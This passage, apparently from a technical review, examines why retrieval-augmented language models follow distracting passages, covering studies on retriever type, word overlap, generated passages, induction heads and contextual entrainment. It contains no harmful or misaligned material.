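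Replacing a filler passage with a hard negative always adds the same amount to the denominator, so each replacement lowers the share by less as the denominator grows. The share is therefore a convex function of p, falling throughout but at a decreasing rate. If D is the denominator and γ is the amount by which it grows as p goes from 0 to 1, the slope is −gγ/D² and the second derivative is 2gγ²/D³, which is positive.

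Suppose, for example, that T is 128,000, g is 125, Δf is 8.5 and Δh is 2.67, which is consistent with the scores measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The gold passage then gets 83% of the attention with no hard negatives, 52% when they make up 1% of the distractors, and 12% when they make up 10%. Raising them from 10% to 11% of the distractors lowers its share only to 11%. Going from no hard negatives to 10% causes 87% of the fall in attention that would occur if every distractor were a hard negative.

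At 4,000 tokens the same numbers give only 26%, because the gold passage initially makes up most of the denominator. Accuracy also fell more evenly in short prompts. On Natural Questions with filler, three of the four models had drop ratios between 0.24 and 0.32 at this length, and the fourth had a ratio slightly below zero. The paper's version of the formula, which sets g to 1, would predict a ratio above 0.9 at both lengths. Repantis and colleagues used even shorter prompts, of about 1,500 tokens, so their four remaining hard snippets probably caused only somewhat more than a proportional share of the harm.

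Accuracy does not fall in proportion to attention share. In the example, the share falls by more than a third when 1% of the distractors are hard, yet Llama-3.1-8B lost hardly any accuracy with that mix. A model may answer well until the share becomes quite low, as Liu's results with rival values also suggested. Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen attention by lowering its temperature, which should have favoured the gold passage. Accuracy fell, perhaps because the model had been trained at the normal temperature.

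This uneven harm limits what filtering can achieve. Gao and colleagues started with a prompt of 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the distractors were hard, and removed the hard ones step by step. In a second series, they started with 20% hard distractors and removed distractors at random. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series until 47,000 tokens were left, so the gain up to that point came from shortening the prompt. Removing hard distractors did better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the distractors.

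### BM25 and embedding-based distractors on the same questions

Tests that take their distractors only from BM25 can't separate the effect of shared words from the effect of similar meaning. Comparing BM25 with an embedding-based retriever comes closer. Repantis and colleagues compared BM25 with the embedding model BGE-small by adding up to 79 high-ranked snippets, each 80 words long, to the gold snippet given to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Exact match fell from 31.0% to 24.0% with BM25's snippets and to 23.0% with BGE-small's. F1 fell from 57.5 to 41.1 with BM25 and to 40.5 with BGE-small.

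The similar declines show that the loss isn't limited to passages chosen by word matching. But the two retrievers may have returned largely the same snippets, so this similarity doesn't establish that words and meaning matter equally. SQuAD takes dozens of paragraphs from each Wikipedia article it uses, so both lists of 79 probably contained much of the question's source article. The study doesn't report how much the lists overlapped. The prompts also grew longer as snippets were added, which would lower both curves similarly. The test didn't filter out snippets containing the answer, so some of the "distractors" may have helped.

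Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, did find a difference between retrievers. They drew distractors from 21 million Wikipedia passages, which gives two retrievers more room to return different passages. Each prompt contained one gold passage and a varying number of distractors without the answer string, in random order. The distractors came from BM25, from one of two embedding-based retrievers (Contriever and e5), or from random sampling. All three language models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse with distractors from e5 than with those from BM25 or random sampling. The same ordering appeared on a second question set.

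The fixed gold passage matters because, without it, differences in accuracy can also reflect how well each retriever finds the gold passage. In a separate test with ordinary search results, accuracy fell more sharply with e5 than with BM25 as the number of passages grew. That could happen even if the two retrievers' distractors were equally harmful. Because e5 finds the gold passage more often and earlier, its later results add mostly distractors, while BM25's later results still add some gold passages.

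Jin and colleagues print the top five distractors from each retriever for one randomly chosen question, "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?" If "winds" and "blow" count as matches, every BM25 passage contains four of the question's five content words (south, west, wind, blows, Nigeria), while the e5 passages contain between two and four. But all five e5 passages are about Nigeria, while four of the BM25 passages are about other things, such as the Gulf Stream and the British climate. In this case e5, whose distractors were more harmful overall, returned passages with less word overlap but closer to the question's topic.

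The e5 passages also come closer to containing a rival answer. The top one describes the wind reaching southern Nigeria in February and the north in June, whereas the reference answer is "Till September". The top BM25 passage nearly gives the correct answer, since it says that south-west winds bring heavy rain to a part of Nigeria where the wet season ends in September. The filter missed this passage because it lacks the exact words "Till September". If this happened more often with BM25 than with e5, it would make BM25's distractors look less harmful, but one question isn't enough to tell whether it did.

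Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used a language model instead of a string filter to identify irrelevant passages, then scored those passages with Amiraz and colleagues' measure of distracting effect. On average across three question sets, the top ten results contained at least one passage scoring above 0.8 for 50.5% of questions with BM25 and 62.8% with BGE, an embedding-based retriever. BGE also returned more relevant passages and therefore fewer irrelevant ones, so the gap per irrelevant passage is probably larger.

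In another of their results, a reranker reordered BM25's top 25 passages, and the share of questions with a highly distracting passage in the top ten rose from 50.5% to 59.6%. The pool of passages was the same, and BM25 had already selected all 25 for their word matches, so the increase suggests that something beyond weighted word counts makes a passage distracting. Distracting passages could be closer in meaning to the question, but a reranker can also respond to word order and phrasing, which BM25 ignores.

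These comparisons count against the simplest version of the overlap hypothesis, in which the passage with the most matching words misleads the model most. They are less informative about copying by pattern matching, which could depend more on a phrase beside a name than on the total number of shared words. No published study appears to compare BM25 and embedding-based distractors on the same questions and also count the answers copied from them. Jin and colleagues and Repantis and colleagues report accuracy, and Cuconasu and colleagues report failures to abstain. A more direct test would use passages that one retriever ranks high and the other ranks low, remove any that give the right answer in different wording, and record which entity the model names.

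## Word overlap and embedding similarity as predictors of which passage the model follows

Changing the retriever changes both a distractor's wording and its meaning. Another approach is to score each passage for word overlap and embedding similarity, then check which score better predicts which passage a model follows. Wan and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models that are now old: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4.

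They used contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web paragraphs that argued for one answer or the other. Each prompt contained one paragraph for "Yes" and one for "No", and told the model to answer only from that text. Their outcome measure is a paragraph's win rate:

win rate = pairings in which the model's answer agrees with the paragraph / all its pairings

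Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair was shown in both orders. A "Yes" paragraph paired with six "No" paragraphs therefore has twelve trials, and if the model answers "Yes" in nine of them, the paragraph's win rate is 75%.

Embedding similarity to the question correlated strongly with win rate for every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest n-gram shared with the question correlated positively but more weakly, and readability and vocabulary size did not correlate with win rate. The exception is weak evidence that GPT-4 differs from the other models, because its analysis covered only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 for LLaMA-2 Chat, 304 for Claude Instant, 318 for WizardLM and 334 for Vicuna. A correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be distinguishable from zero with 38 paragraphs, but only 0.11 to 0.13 with the larger samples.

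The weaker result for n-grams doesn't show that meaning matters more than wording. The longest run of shared words is a coarse measure, averaging about 2.4 words in paragraphs the researchers had barely edited. The researchers also put the question's key terms in quotation marks when they searched Google, so most paragraphs probably contained those terms, which left less variation in wording to measure. Embedding similarity is a finer measure and reflects wording as well as meaning.

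Win rates are indirect evidence about wrong-entity answers because they measure which paragraph the model followed, not whether it made a mistake. A model that answers "Yes" or "No" has no name to copy, and often neither paragraph is wrong. For example, when the question is whether coral snakes live in Africa, one paragraph says Old World species live there and the other describes where coral snakes live in the United States.

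### Putting the question in front of a paragraph

Wan and colleagues also edited the "Yes" paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Edits meant to make a paragraph more relevant raised win rates compared with this control, while style changes had little effect or lowered them. The table gives the average length of the longest n-gram shared with the question after some of these edits.

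| Edit | Aim | Longest shared run, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence repeating the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite around the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| One sentence stating the answer | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Sentences with related keywords | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Contact details at the end | Style | 2.41 |
| More objective rewrite | Style | 2.15 |

The first edit added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself to the start of the paragraph. This raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence or argument. Because the rest of the paragraph stayed the same, this result is better evidence than the correlations that wording has an effect.

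Besides repeating words, however, the prefix marks the paragraph as relevant, so a prefix that described the topic in different words might work as well. Only "Yes" paragraphs received the prefix, so a general shift towards "Yes" would also raise their win rate. Repeating "is aspartame linked to cancer", unlike adding "Thanks for reading!", could cause such a shift. Adding the prefix to "No" paragraphs would test for it.

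Repeating the question seems to have little effect when the extra copy isn't attached to one of two competing passages. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question appearing one, three or five times in the prompt. Accuracy rose by up to 6%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Generated passages against retrieved ones

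Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, measured something much closer to wrong-entity answers. They paired a Wikipedia passage from a retriever with a background passage that a language model wrote for the same question. They kept a question only if each passage, shown alone, led the model to an answer found in that passage, and only one of the two answers was correct. They then showed the model both passages in random order and recorded which answer it gave.

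The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the incorrect passage's answer. In each row, the same model wrote the generated passages and answered the questions.

| Model | Generated distractor, Natural Questions | Generated distractor, TriviaQA | Retrieved distractor, Natural Questions | Retrieved distractor, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 76.5% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8% | 73.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
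| Llama2-13B | 72.2% | 72.1% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 65.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% |

The models usually gave the generated passage's answer, whether or not it was right. However, the two kinds of distractor come from different questions, and a model that writes a false passage may already give the false answer from memory. To control for this, Tan and colleagues kept only questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from both passages' answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 still followed the false generated passage 67.8% of the time and the correct retrieved passage 12.9% of the time.

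Generated passages were also worded more like the question than retrieved ones were. Tan and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in both. They scored each sentence of a passage against the question and took the highest score. In a subset of Natural Questions where only the retrieved passage was right, the average for Llama2-13B was 0.186 for generated passages and 0.116 for retrieved ones. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the averages were 0.399 and 0.184. Generated passages were also closer to the question when measured with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's word vectors.

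To see whether similarity could explain the preference, they calculated a relative gap for each question:

gap = (S_gen − S_ret) / (S_gen + S_ret)

S_gen and S_ret are the generated and retrieved passages' similarities to the question. When the questions were sorted by the gap between S_gen and S_ret and divided into five equal groups, the preference for generated passages generally grew as the gap shifted in their favor. In these questions, the retrieved passage was the gold passage and the generated passage was the distractor. The result therefore supports the idea, suggested by the shared 4-grams in AddSent successes, that the distractor's overlap with the question relative to the gold passage's overlap matters.

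The fact that similarity predicts which passage a model follows doesn't show that it causes the preference. Tan and colleagues found it difficult to get models to write passages that answered the question while staying unlike it. One of their examples asks which city was Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage states that "the capital of Pakistan was Karachi" in those years. The retrieved passage says that the capital moved temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 1960s and later to Islamabad. Their Jaccard scores against the question are 0.47 and 0.16, a relative gap of 0.49, and GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi". The false passage shares more words with the question, but it also answers the question directly, while the gold passage requires the reader to work out the dates.

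Generated passages were also more complete than the retriever's, which were fixed-length pieces of articles and often broke off mid-sentence. Tan and colleagues therefore compared complete generated passages with longer generated passages cut to the same length, either at the end of a sentence or at any word. They kept only questions for which the three versions were about equally similar to the question. The table converts their preference scores into the number of times a model gave the generated passage's answer for each time it gave the correct answer from the retrieved passage.

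| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama2-13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Cut after a sentence | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Cut at any word | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Cutting the passage removed more than half of the ratio in three of the four columns, while similarity stayed roughly constant. Broken sentences made little difference, so the effect probably depended on whether the passage developed its point to the end. Similarity could explain the remaining preference, since even the cut passages were closer to the question than the retrieved ones, but so could directness.

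Changing the retriever had almost no effect on which passage the model followed. Tan and colleagues' preference score runs from −1, if the model always gives the retrieved passage's answer, to 1, if it always gives the generated one's. For Llama2-7B, the score was 0.507 with passages from the word-matching retriever BM25 and 0.502 with passages from the embedding-based Contriever. If word overlap were decisive, the model should have followed the BM25 passages more often than the Contriever ones. This is only weak evidence, because each retriever produced its own set of questions and the paper doesn't compare the two sets' overlap.

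### Overlap with the passage that contains the answer

An older line of research measured overlap only between the question and the gold passage. Shinoda and colleagues found higher accuracy on questions with an overlap above 0.3, including with a larger version of BERT, which scored 87.1% on those questions and 78.7% on the others in their development set. The difference was again much smaller on the test set, 79.3% against 77.9%.

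Training on 70,000 synonym-swapped questions raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on low-overlap test questions from 70.9% to 73.6%, slightly above its 73.1% on the other questions. The dependence on shared words therefore came at least partly from the training data, but a gap of nearly 7 points remained on the development set.

One of their examples contains a natural distractor. The question is who was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl before Peyton Manning. The passage calls Manning "the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl", which nearly repeats the question's wording, and then says that John Elway held "the past record". BERT took its answer from the sentence about Manning. The question's overlap with the whole passage was 0.88, a high score that doesn't show that most of the matching words were in the wrong sentence.

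*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in much newer models on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Performance tended to be lower on datasets where the two sentences shared less wording. Those datasets also tended to have longer sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shared wording from the effect of sentence length.

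### Later tests on real search results

Tests on newer models give less support to overlap as a general predictor. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 5,490 pairs, each containing a real fact-checked claim and a piece of web evidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B whether each claim was true, with and without the evidence.

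The researchers measure how far the evidence moves the model in the right direction, as a share of how far it could have moved. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7. That is a rise of 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, so the score for "False" is 0.5. They calculate similar scores for "True" and "None", where a fall counts as movement in the right direction, and average the three.

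Hagström and colleagues found that the share of the claim's words that also occurred in supporting evidence was the best of their measured predictors for Llama in an artificial dataset. In real search results, it correlated only weakly with the outcome. Evidence from fact-checking sites had more influence, which they tentatively attribute to its direct and assertive language. They conclude that overlap alone can't predict how models use real evidence, and warn that their correlations don't establish causes.

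The low correlation may also reflect the choice of evidence. A reranker had already selected the passages closest to each claim, so few poor matches may have been left to compare. Each prompt also contained only one piece of evidence, so the experiment tests whether a model follows a passage at all, while Wan and colleagues and Tan and colleagues tested which of two passages it follows.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used current models to repeat Wan and colleagues' comparison of the two predictors. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) relies on earlier work for the claim that relevance to the question decides which conflicting passage a model follows. Research on conflicting passages has moved to other properties. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies the credibility of sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) extends the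 paired design to groups of documents and finds that paraphrased repetition can outweigh a greater variety of information.

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) is relevant to the preference for generated text that Tan and colleagues reported. It compares versions of the same retrieved documents, rewritten or shortened in several ways, some of which used a language model. When the versions kept similar amounts of the original content, whether a language model had produced them no longer affected accuracy. The apparent advantage of model-written text came from how much of the answer-bearing content each method kept.

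### How a correlation can disappear

The same thing could happen to a correlation between overlap and wrong-entity answers. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 questions, each with a gold passage and one distractor. It gives the number of wrong-entity answers in each group.

| Distractor's relatedness | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
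| Low | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All distractors | 85 of 500 (17%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |

Within each level of relatedness, overlap makes no difference to the error rate. The overall rate in the bottom row is twice as high for high overlap only because 400 of the 500 high-overlap distractors are closely related to the question, compared with 100 of the 500 low-overlap ones. With other numbers, an apparent effect of relatedness could come entirely from overlap.

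Holding relatedness fixed removes the false effect only if the researcher measures relatedness accurately. Suppose the measure puts a random fifth of the distractors in the wrong row. Among those it labels as closely related, the error rate becomes 19% with high overlap and 12.5% with low overlap. Among the rest, the rates are 12.5% and 6%. Overlap now appears to raise the error rate in both rows, although it still has no effect.

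Holding embedding similarity fixed to control for subject matter also holds some of the wording fixed, which can hide a real effect of word overlap. Ratings from people who judge only the subject matter would be a better measure, though shared words may influence these ratings too.

### A regression for both effects

Overlap and relatedness are matters of degree, so a logistic regression is more suitable than a table with two levels of each. Let P be the probability that the model's answer names the distractor's entity. The regression is

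log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂R + β₃G

where D is the distractor's word overlap with the question, R is its topical relatedness and G is the gold passage's word overlap. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a wrong-entity answer. Each coefficient gives the effect of one property with the other two held fixed.

If copying depends on matching words, β₁ should be positive and β₃ negative, because a better match in the gold passage should draw the model towards the right answer. If errors come only from semantic confusion, β₂ should be positive and β₁ close to zero. If only the difference between the two overlaps matters, β₃ should equal −β₁.

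Suppose β₁ is 2, β₃ is −2 and the error rate is 10% when the overlaps are equal. In the library example, the gold passage had an overlap of 0.6 and Distractor A had 0.8. The difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of an error by exp(0.4), or 1.49, which raises the error rate to about 14%. A distractor with an overlap of 0.2 and the same relatedness would lower the error rate to about 5%.

A real analysis would need at least one more term, indicating whether the distractor offers a rival answer. In the examples from Amiraz and colleagues, the presence of a rival answer separated harmful distractors from harmless ones better than overlap did. Without this term, the estimated effect of overlap or relatedness could include the effect of the rival answer. A product term, D × R, would show whether shared words matter more when the topic also matches.

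Researchers often give each question its own intercept, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. But if every question has a single gold passage, that passage's overlap with the question (G) never varies within a question, and the regression can't distinguish its effect from the question's difficulty. Separating the two would require gold passages in several wordings for each question.

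Two studies include parts of such an analysis. *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (2025) used logistic regression to find which features of a distractor best predicted whether a model chose the right next sentence of a story. In English, the best predictor for GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA 3 was the distractor's distance from the right place in the story. The models rejected more distant sentences more easily. Distance is a rough measure of relatedness, but nearby sentences also tend to share names and other words.

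*Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) separates two related predictors of answer quality on HotpotQA: how much of the gold evidence the retriever ranked in its top five results, and whether the answer was still in the text that reached the model. The first explained 8.5% of the variation in F1 on its own, and adding the second raised this to 25.7%. With both predictors included, the standardized coefficients were 0.10 for retrieval and 0.46 for the answer's presence. The same analysis of word overlap and embedding similarity would show how much each adds to the other in predicting which passage the model follows.

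Ordinary search results would make that estimate imprecise, because few of their passages have one property without the other. In the invented table, the correlation between the two properties is 0.6, so estimating β₁ to a given precision would take about 1.6 times as many questions as it would if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, it would take more than five times as many, so writing the missing kinds of passage would probably be less work than collecting more search results.

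## Copying inside the model

Statistics about passages and answers can't show how a distractor's name gets into the answer, but experiments inside the model can come closer. Researchers switch off chosen attention heads, a method called ablation, and check whether the model still repeats the name. The main experiments of this kind used single sentences, word lists or random tokens rather than passages from a search system, so they show what a model can copy and through which heads, but not how often it copies from a distractor in ordinary use.

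### How an induction head copies

An induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how such a pair continues a repeated sequence. Suppose the prompt contains Distractor A from the library example, "The architect who designed the Marlow town library was Tom Birch", and ends with the unfinished sentence "The architect who designed the Harlow town library was". Copying then takes four steps:

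1. The earlier head copies information from each token into the token after it. "Tom" now carries a record that "was" came before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, the induction head compares the current token, "was", with these records. It attends most to tokens that followed an earlier "was", such as "Tom".
3. The head raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes "Tom" a more likely next word.
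4. Once the model has written "Tom", the same process finds the earlier "Tom" and promotes "Birch".

A single layer could not do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Tom" and the final "was" share no information until the earlier head has copied the first "was" into "Tom".

Whether literal copying leads to "Tom Birch" depends on how the head matches text, because the gold sentence, "The Harlow town library was the work of Anna Reyes", also contains "was", followed by "the". A head that matches one token would promote "Tom" and "the" equally. A head that favours the longest unbroken match would promote "the", because the gold sentence matches the last five words of the prompt and Distractor A matches only the last three ("town library was"). A head that allows one mismatch would promote "Tom", because Distractor A has eight of the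 prompt's nine words in the right order. In Liu's prompts, which restated the evidence sentence, the longest match led to the right value.

Exact form seems to affect these heads. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7B on sentences that repeat a pair of country names. The heads attended most strongly to the repeated item when the second pair had the same surface form as the first, including the order of the names. This experiment measured attention and did not switch the heads off.

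### When the prompt ends in "Answer:"

Many question-answering prompts end with the question and the label "Answer:". The current token is then the colon, and a passage about libraries is unlikely to contain "Answer:". An induction head therefore has nothing to match unless the prompt includes worked examples, in which case it would promote the answers to those examples.

If literal matching causes wrong-entity answers, they should be more common when the model replies in a full sentence than when it must reply with a name alone, because a reply that begins "The architect who designed the Harlow town library was" recreates the unfinished sentence above. If semantic confusion causes them, the form of the reply should make little difference. The test needs only one set of passages and questions and two instructions about the form of the answer.

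Literal matching could still have some influence before "Answer:". *HeadMem* (2026) studied heads that locate relevant text in long prompts. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads as a group followed the induction pattern, attending to the token after a match. The study measured this attention at question words that also occurred earlier in the prompt. In the library example, such a head could attend from "designed" in the question to the word after "designed" in Distractor A. That word is "the", not "Tom", so further steps would have to connect the match to the name.

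### Copying without matching text

Some copying happens without any match. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a token becomes more likely as an answer just because it has appeared in the prompt, an effect they named contextual entrainment. They placed a short context before a factual question and measured the change in each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The table shows their four kinds of context for the question of what colour mangoes are on the inside.

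| Context | Example | Token from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The counterfactual statement is false, but it is about bananas, so it doesn't give a rival answer to the question about mangoes.

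Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model, related, irrelevant and random contexts all raised the score of the token they contained. These tokens usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. A single random word has no sentence pattern to match and no connection with the question, so neither an induction head nor semantic confusion can explain why its score rose.

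Meaning still affected the size of the gain. Counterfactual statements had a stronger effect than true ones, and word overlap can't explain this difference because "bananas are white" and "bananas are green" match the question's wording equally well.

Related contexts sometimes helped the correct answer too. Without added context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, its top continuations included "Spanish". The added sentence apparently made clear that the prompt called for the name of a language.

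Entrainment alone doesn't explain why one distractor would mislead a model more than another. In the library example, it would raise the scores of Tom Birch, Peter Lund and Anna Reyes alike. If same-pattern distractors cause more errors, something else has to favour the name in the matching sentence.

### Switching off the entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues also searched for the heads responsible by attaching an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to raise the correct answer's score relative to the distracting token's while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. The table gives average results on test questions that the search had not used.

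| Measure | Heads on, no context | Heads on, context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct city's score | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting city's score | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distracting city's rank | 1756.7 | 37.5 | 1707.3 | 1289.6 |

Adding the context raised the distracting city's average rank among all tokens from 1756.7 to 37.5. When the 36 heads were turned off, its average rank with the context was 1289.6. Turning off the heads is an intervention, so this result is better evidence of cause than a measurement of attention.

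However, these figures come from questions the model essentially always got right, since the correct city had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions. A gap of 10.76 makes the correct city about 47,000 times as probable as the distracting one, and a gap of 7.69 makes it about 2,200 times as probable. Other kinds of question had much smaller gaps. For the inside colour of fruit, the average gap with the heads on and a distracting context was 0.97. At that gap, the correct answer would be only 2.6 times as probable as the distracting one, so entrainment could more easily change the answer.

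The heads probably also pass on associations, such as the one between Germany and its real capital, as well as repeating tokens from the prompt. In one example, the context falsely gave Moscow as Germany's capital, and the question asked for Nigeria's. The model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth, although the context didn't mention Berlin. With the heads turned off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

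Niu and colleagues found different sets of 30 to 110 heads for different kinds of fact, and concluded that entrainment heads are task-specific. Zheng and Shi (2026) revise this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They tested 19 kinds of relation with true sentences in the question's own pattern, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", using the same model and a similar search to select 80 heads at a time. The 80 heads chosen from a mixture of relations shared an average of about 33 heads with each set chosen for a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

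Switching off the general set more than reversed the distractor's effect. Zheng and Shi define recovery as

recovery = (gap with heads off − gap with heads on) / (gap without the distractor − gap with heads on)

where both gaps in the numerator include the distractor. A value of 1 means that the heads' removal exactly cancels its effect. The general set averaged 1.46 and sets fitted to one relation averaged 1.40, while heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected averaged only 0.08. Zheng and Shi calculated these values only for cases where the model initially favoured the right answer and the distractor reduced the gap by at least 0.5, which was about three quarters of the test cases. They measured scores rather than written answers, and every distractor shared both topic and sentence pattern with the question, so the two effects remain mixed.

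### From higher scores to wrong answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also measured accuracy. They put a short statement before a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" The statement was either a true one about another subject ("Paris is part of France") or a false answer to the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions.

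| Model | No context | True statement, other subject | False statement, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

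On average, the true statement lowered the base models' scores by 32 points and the instruction-tuned models' scores by 4. The question didn't repeat the start of the statement, so the drops don't depend on an unfinished sentence like the one in the library example. But Liu and Chu don't report what the wrong answers were. A base model may also have continued the text without answering, which might explain Gemma's 7.6%.

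The instruction-tuned models scored about 17 points lower with the false statement. That statement both gives a rival answer and repeats "Tokyo" from the question, so the result can't show which mattered more.

Liu and Chu then switched off heads, using the true statements as context. They mainly measured how much the context raised the average log probability of the same sentence as a reply. Switching off a shared set of 2–4% of the heads reduced this rise from 2.02 to 1.11. Accuracy with the context increased from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% for the intact models without context. Switching off sets fitted to each kind of fact reduced the rise to 0.05, but accuracy with the context reached only 62.1%.

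Suppressing entrainment therefore recovered little of the lost accuracy. Most of the errors may have had another cause, or the ablation may itself have caused errors, since ablating the fitted sets lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no context to copy from.

### Model size

Entrainment changes with model size, but not in one direction. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, and checked the trends on the Pythia models. They fitted the curve

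E(N) = a × N^b

where E is the rise in the distracting token's score, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. A negative b means that larger models show less entrainment.

| Context | b | Rise, smallest model | Rise, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | −0.13 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Irrelevant sentences also had a positive exponent, 0.09. In this study a counterfactual context was a false answer to the question itself, such as Munich as the capital of Germany, so its figures aren't directly comparable to those of Niu and colleagues.

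Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more readily but also filter out more claims that conflict with what they learned in training. The study observed only scores, so it can't show that two separate mechanisms exist. Even in the largest model, a related context raised its token's score about twice as much as a random word did. The models are old and small by the standards of 2026.

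Other evidence suggests that induction heads become less important as models grow, at least for learning from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the copy to the token that came after it in the original. Function-vector heads output a representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word.

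Induction heads and function-vector heads have correlated scores, so switching off one group can also switch off part of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore switched off induction heads while keeping the strongest 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on 19 tasks only about as much as switching off random heads did. Switching off function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy much more.

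The prompts gave ten examples of a task and then a new item. In a task such as finding opposites, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about copying a name from a passage. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on another measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference shrank as models got larger.

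### Copying words and copying meanings

Some heads copy the meaning of a word rather than its exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. The paper tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To find the concept heads, they used words that the model divides into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the end of the repeated tokens, a head that copies one token at a time should promote "w". Feucht and colleagues took each head's output at that point, inserted it into a prompt in which "waxwing" had not appeared earlier, and calculated

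concept score = P("ax" with the inserted output) − P("ax" without it)

averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. Because "ax" is the token after next, a head with a high score must carry more than the next token. These heads also tended to attend to the end of the word they were about to copy, whereas token heads attended to its next token.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off each kind of head separately. The model was given a list of ten words and had to continue a second list, which repeated the words, translated them or gave synonyms or opposites. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. Without the concept heads, it did worse at translation, synonyms and opposites, but could still copy nonsense. It could still copy ordinary English words with either kind of head switched off, because the other kind could copy them too. The results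 were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models tested.

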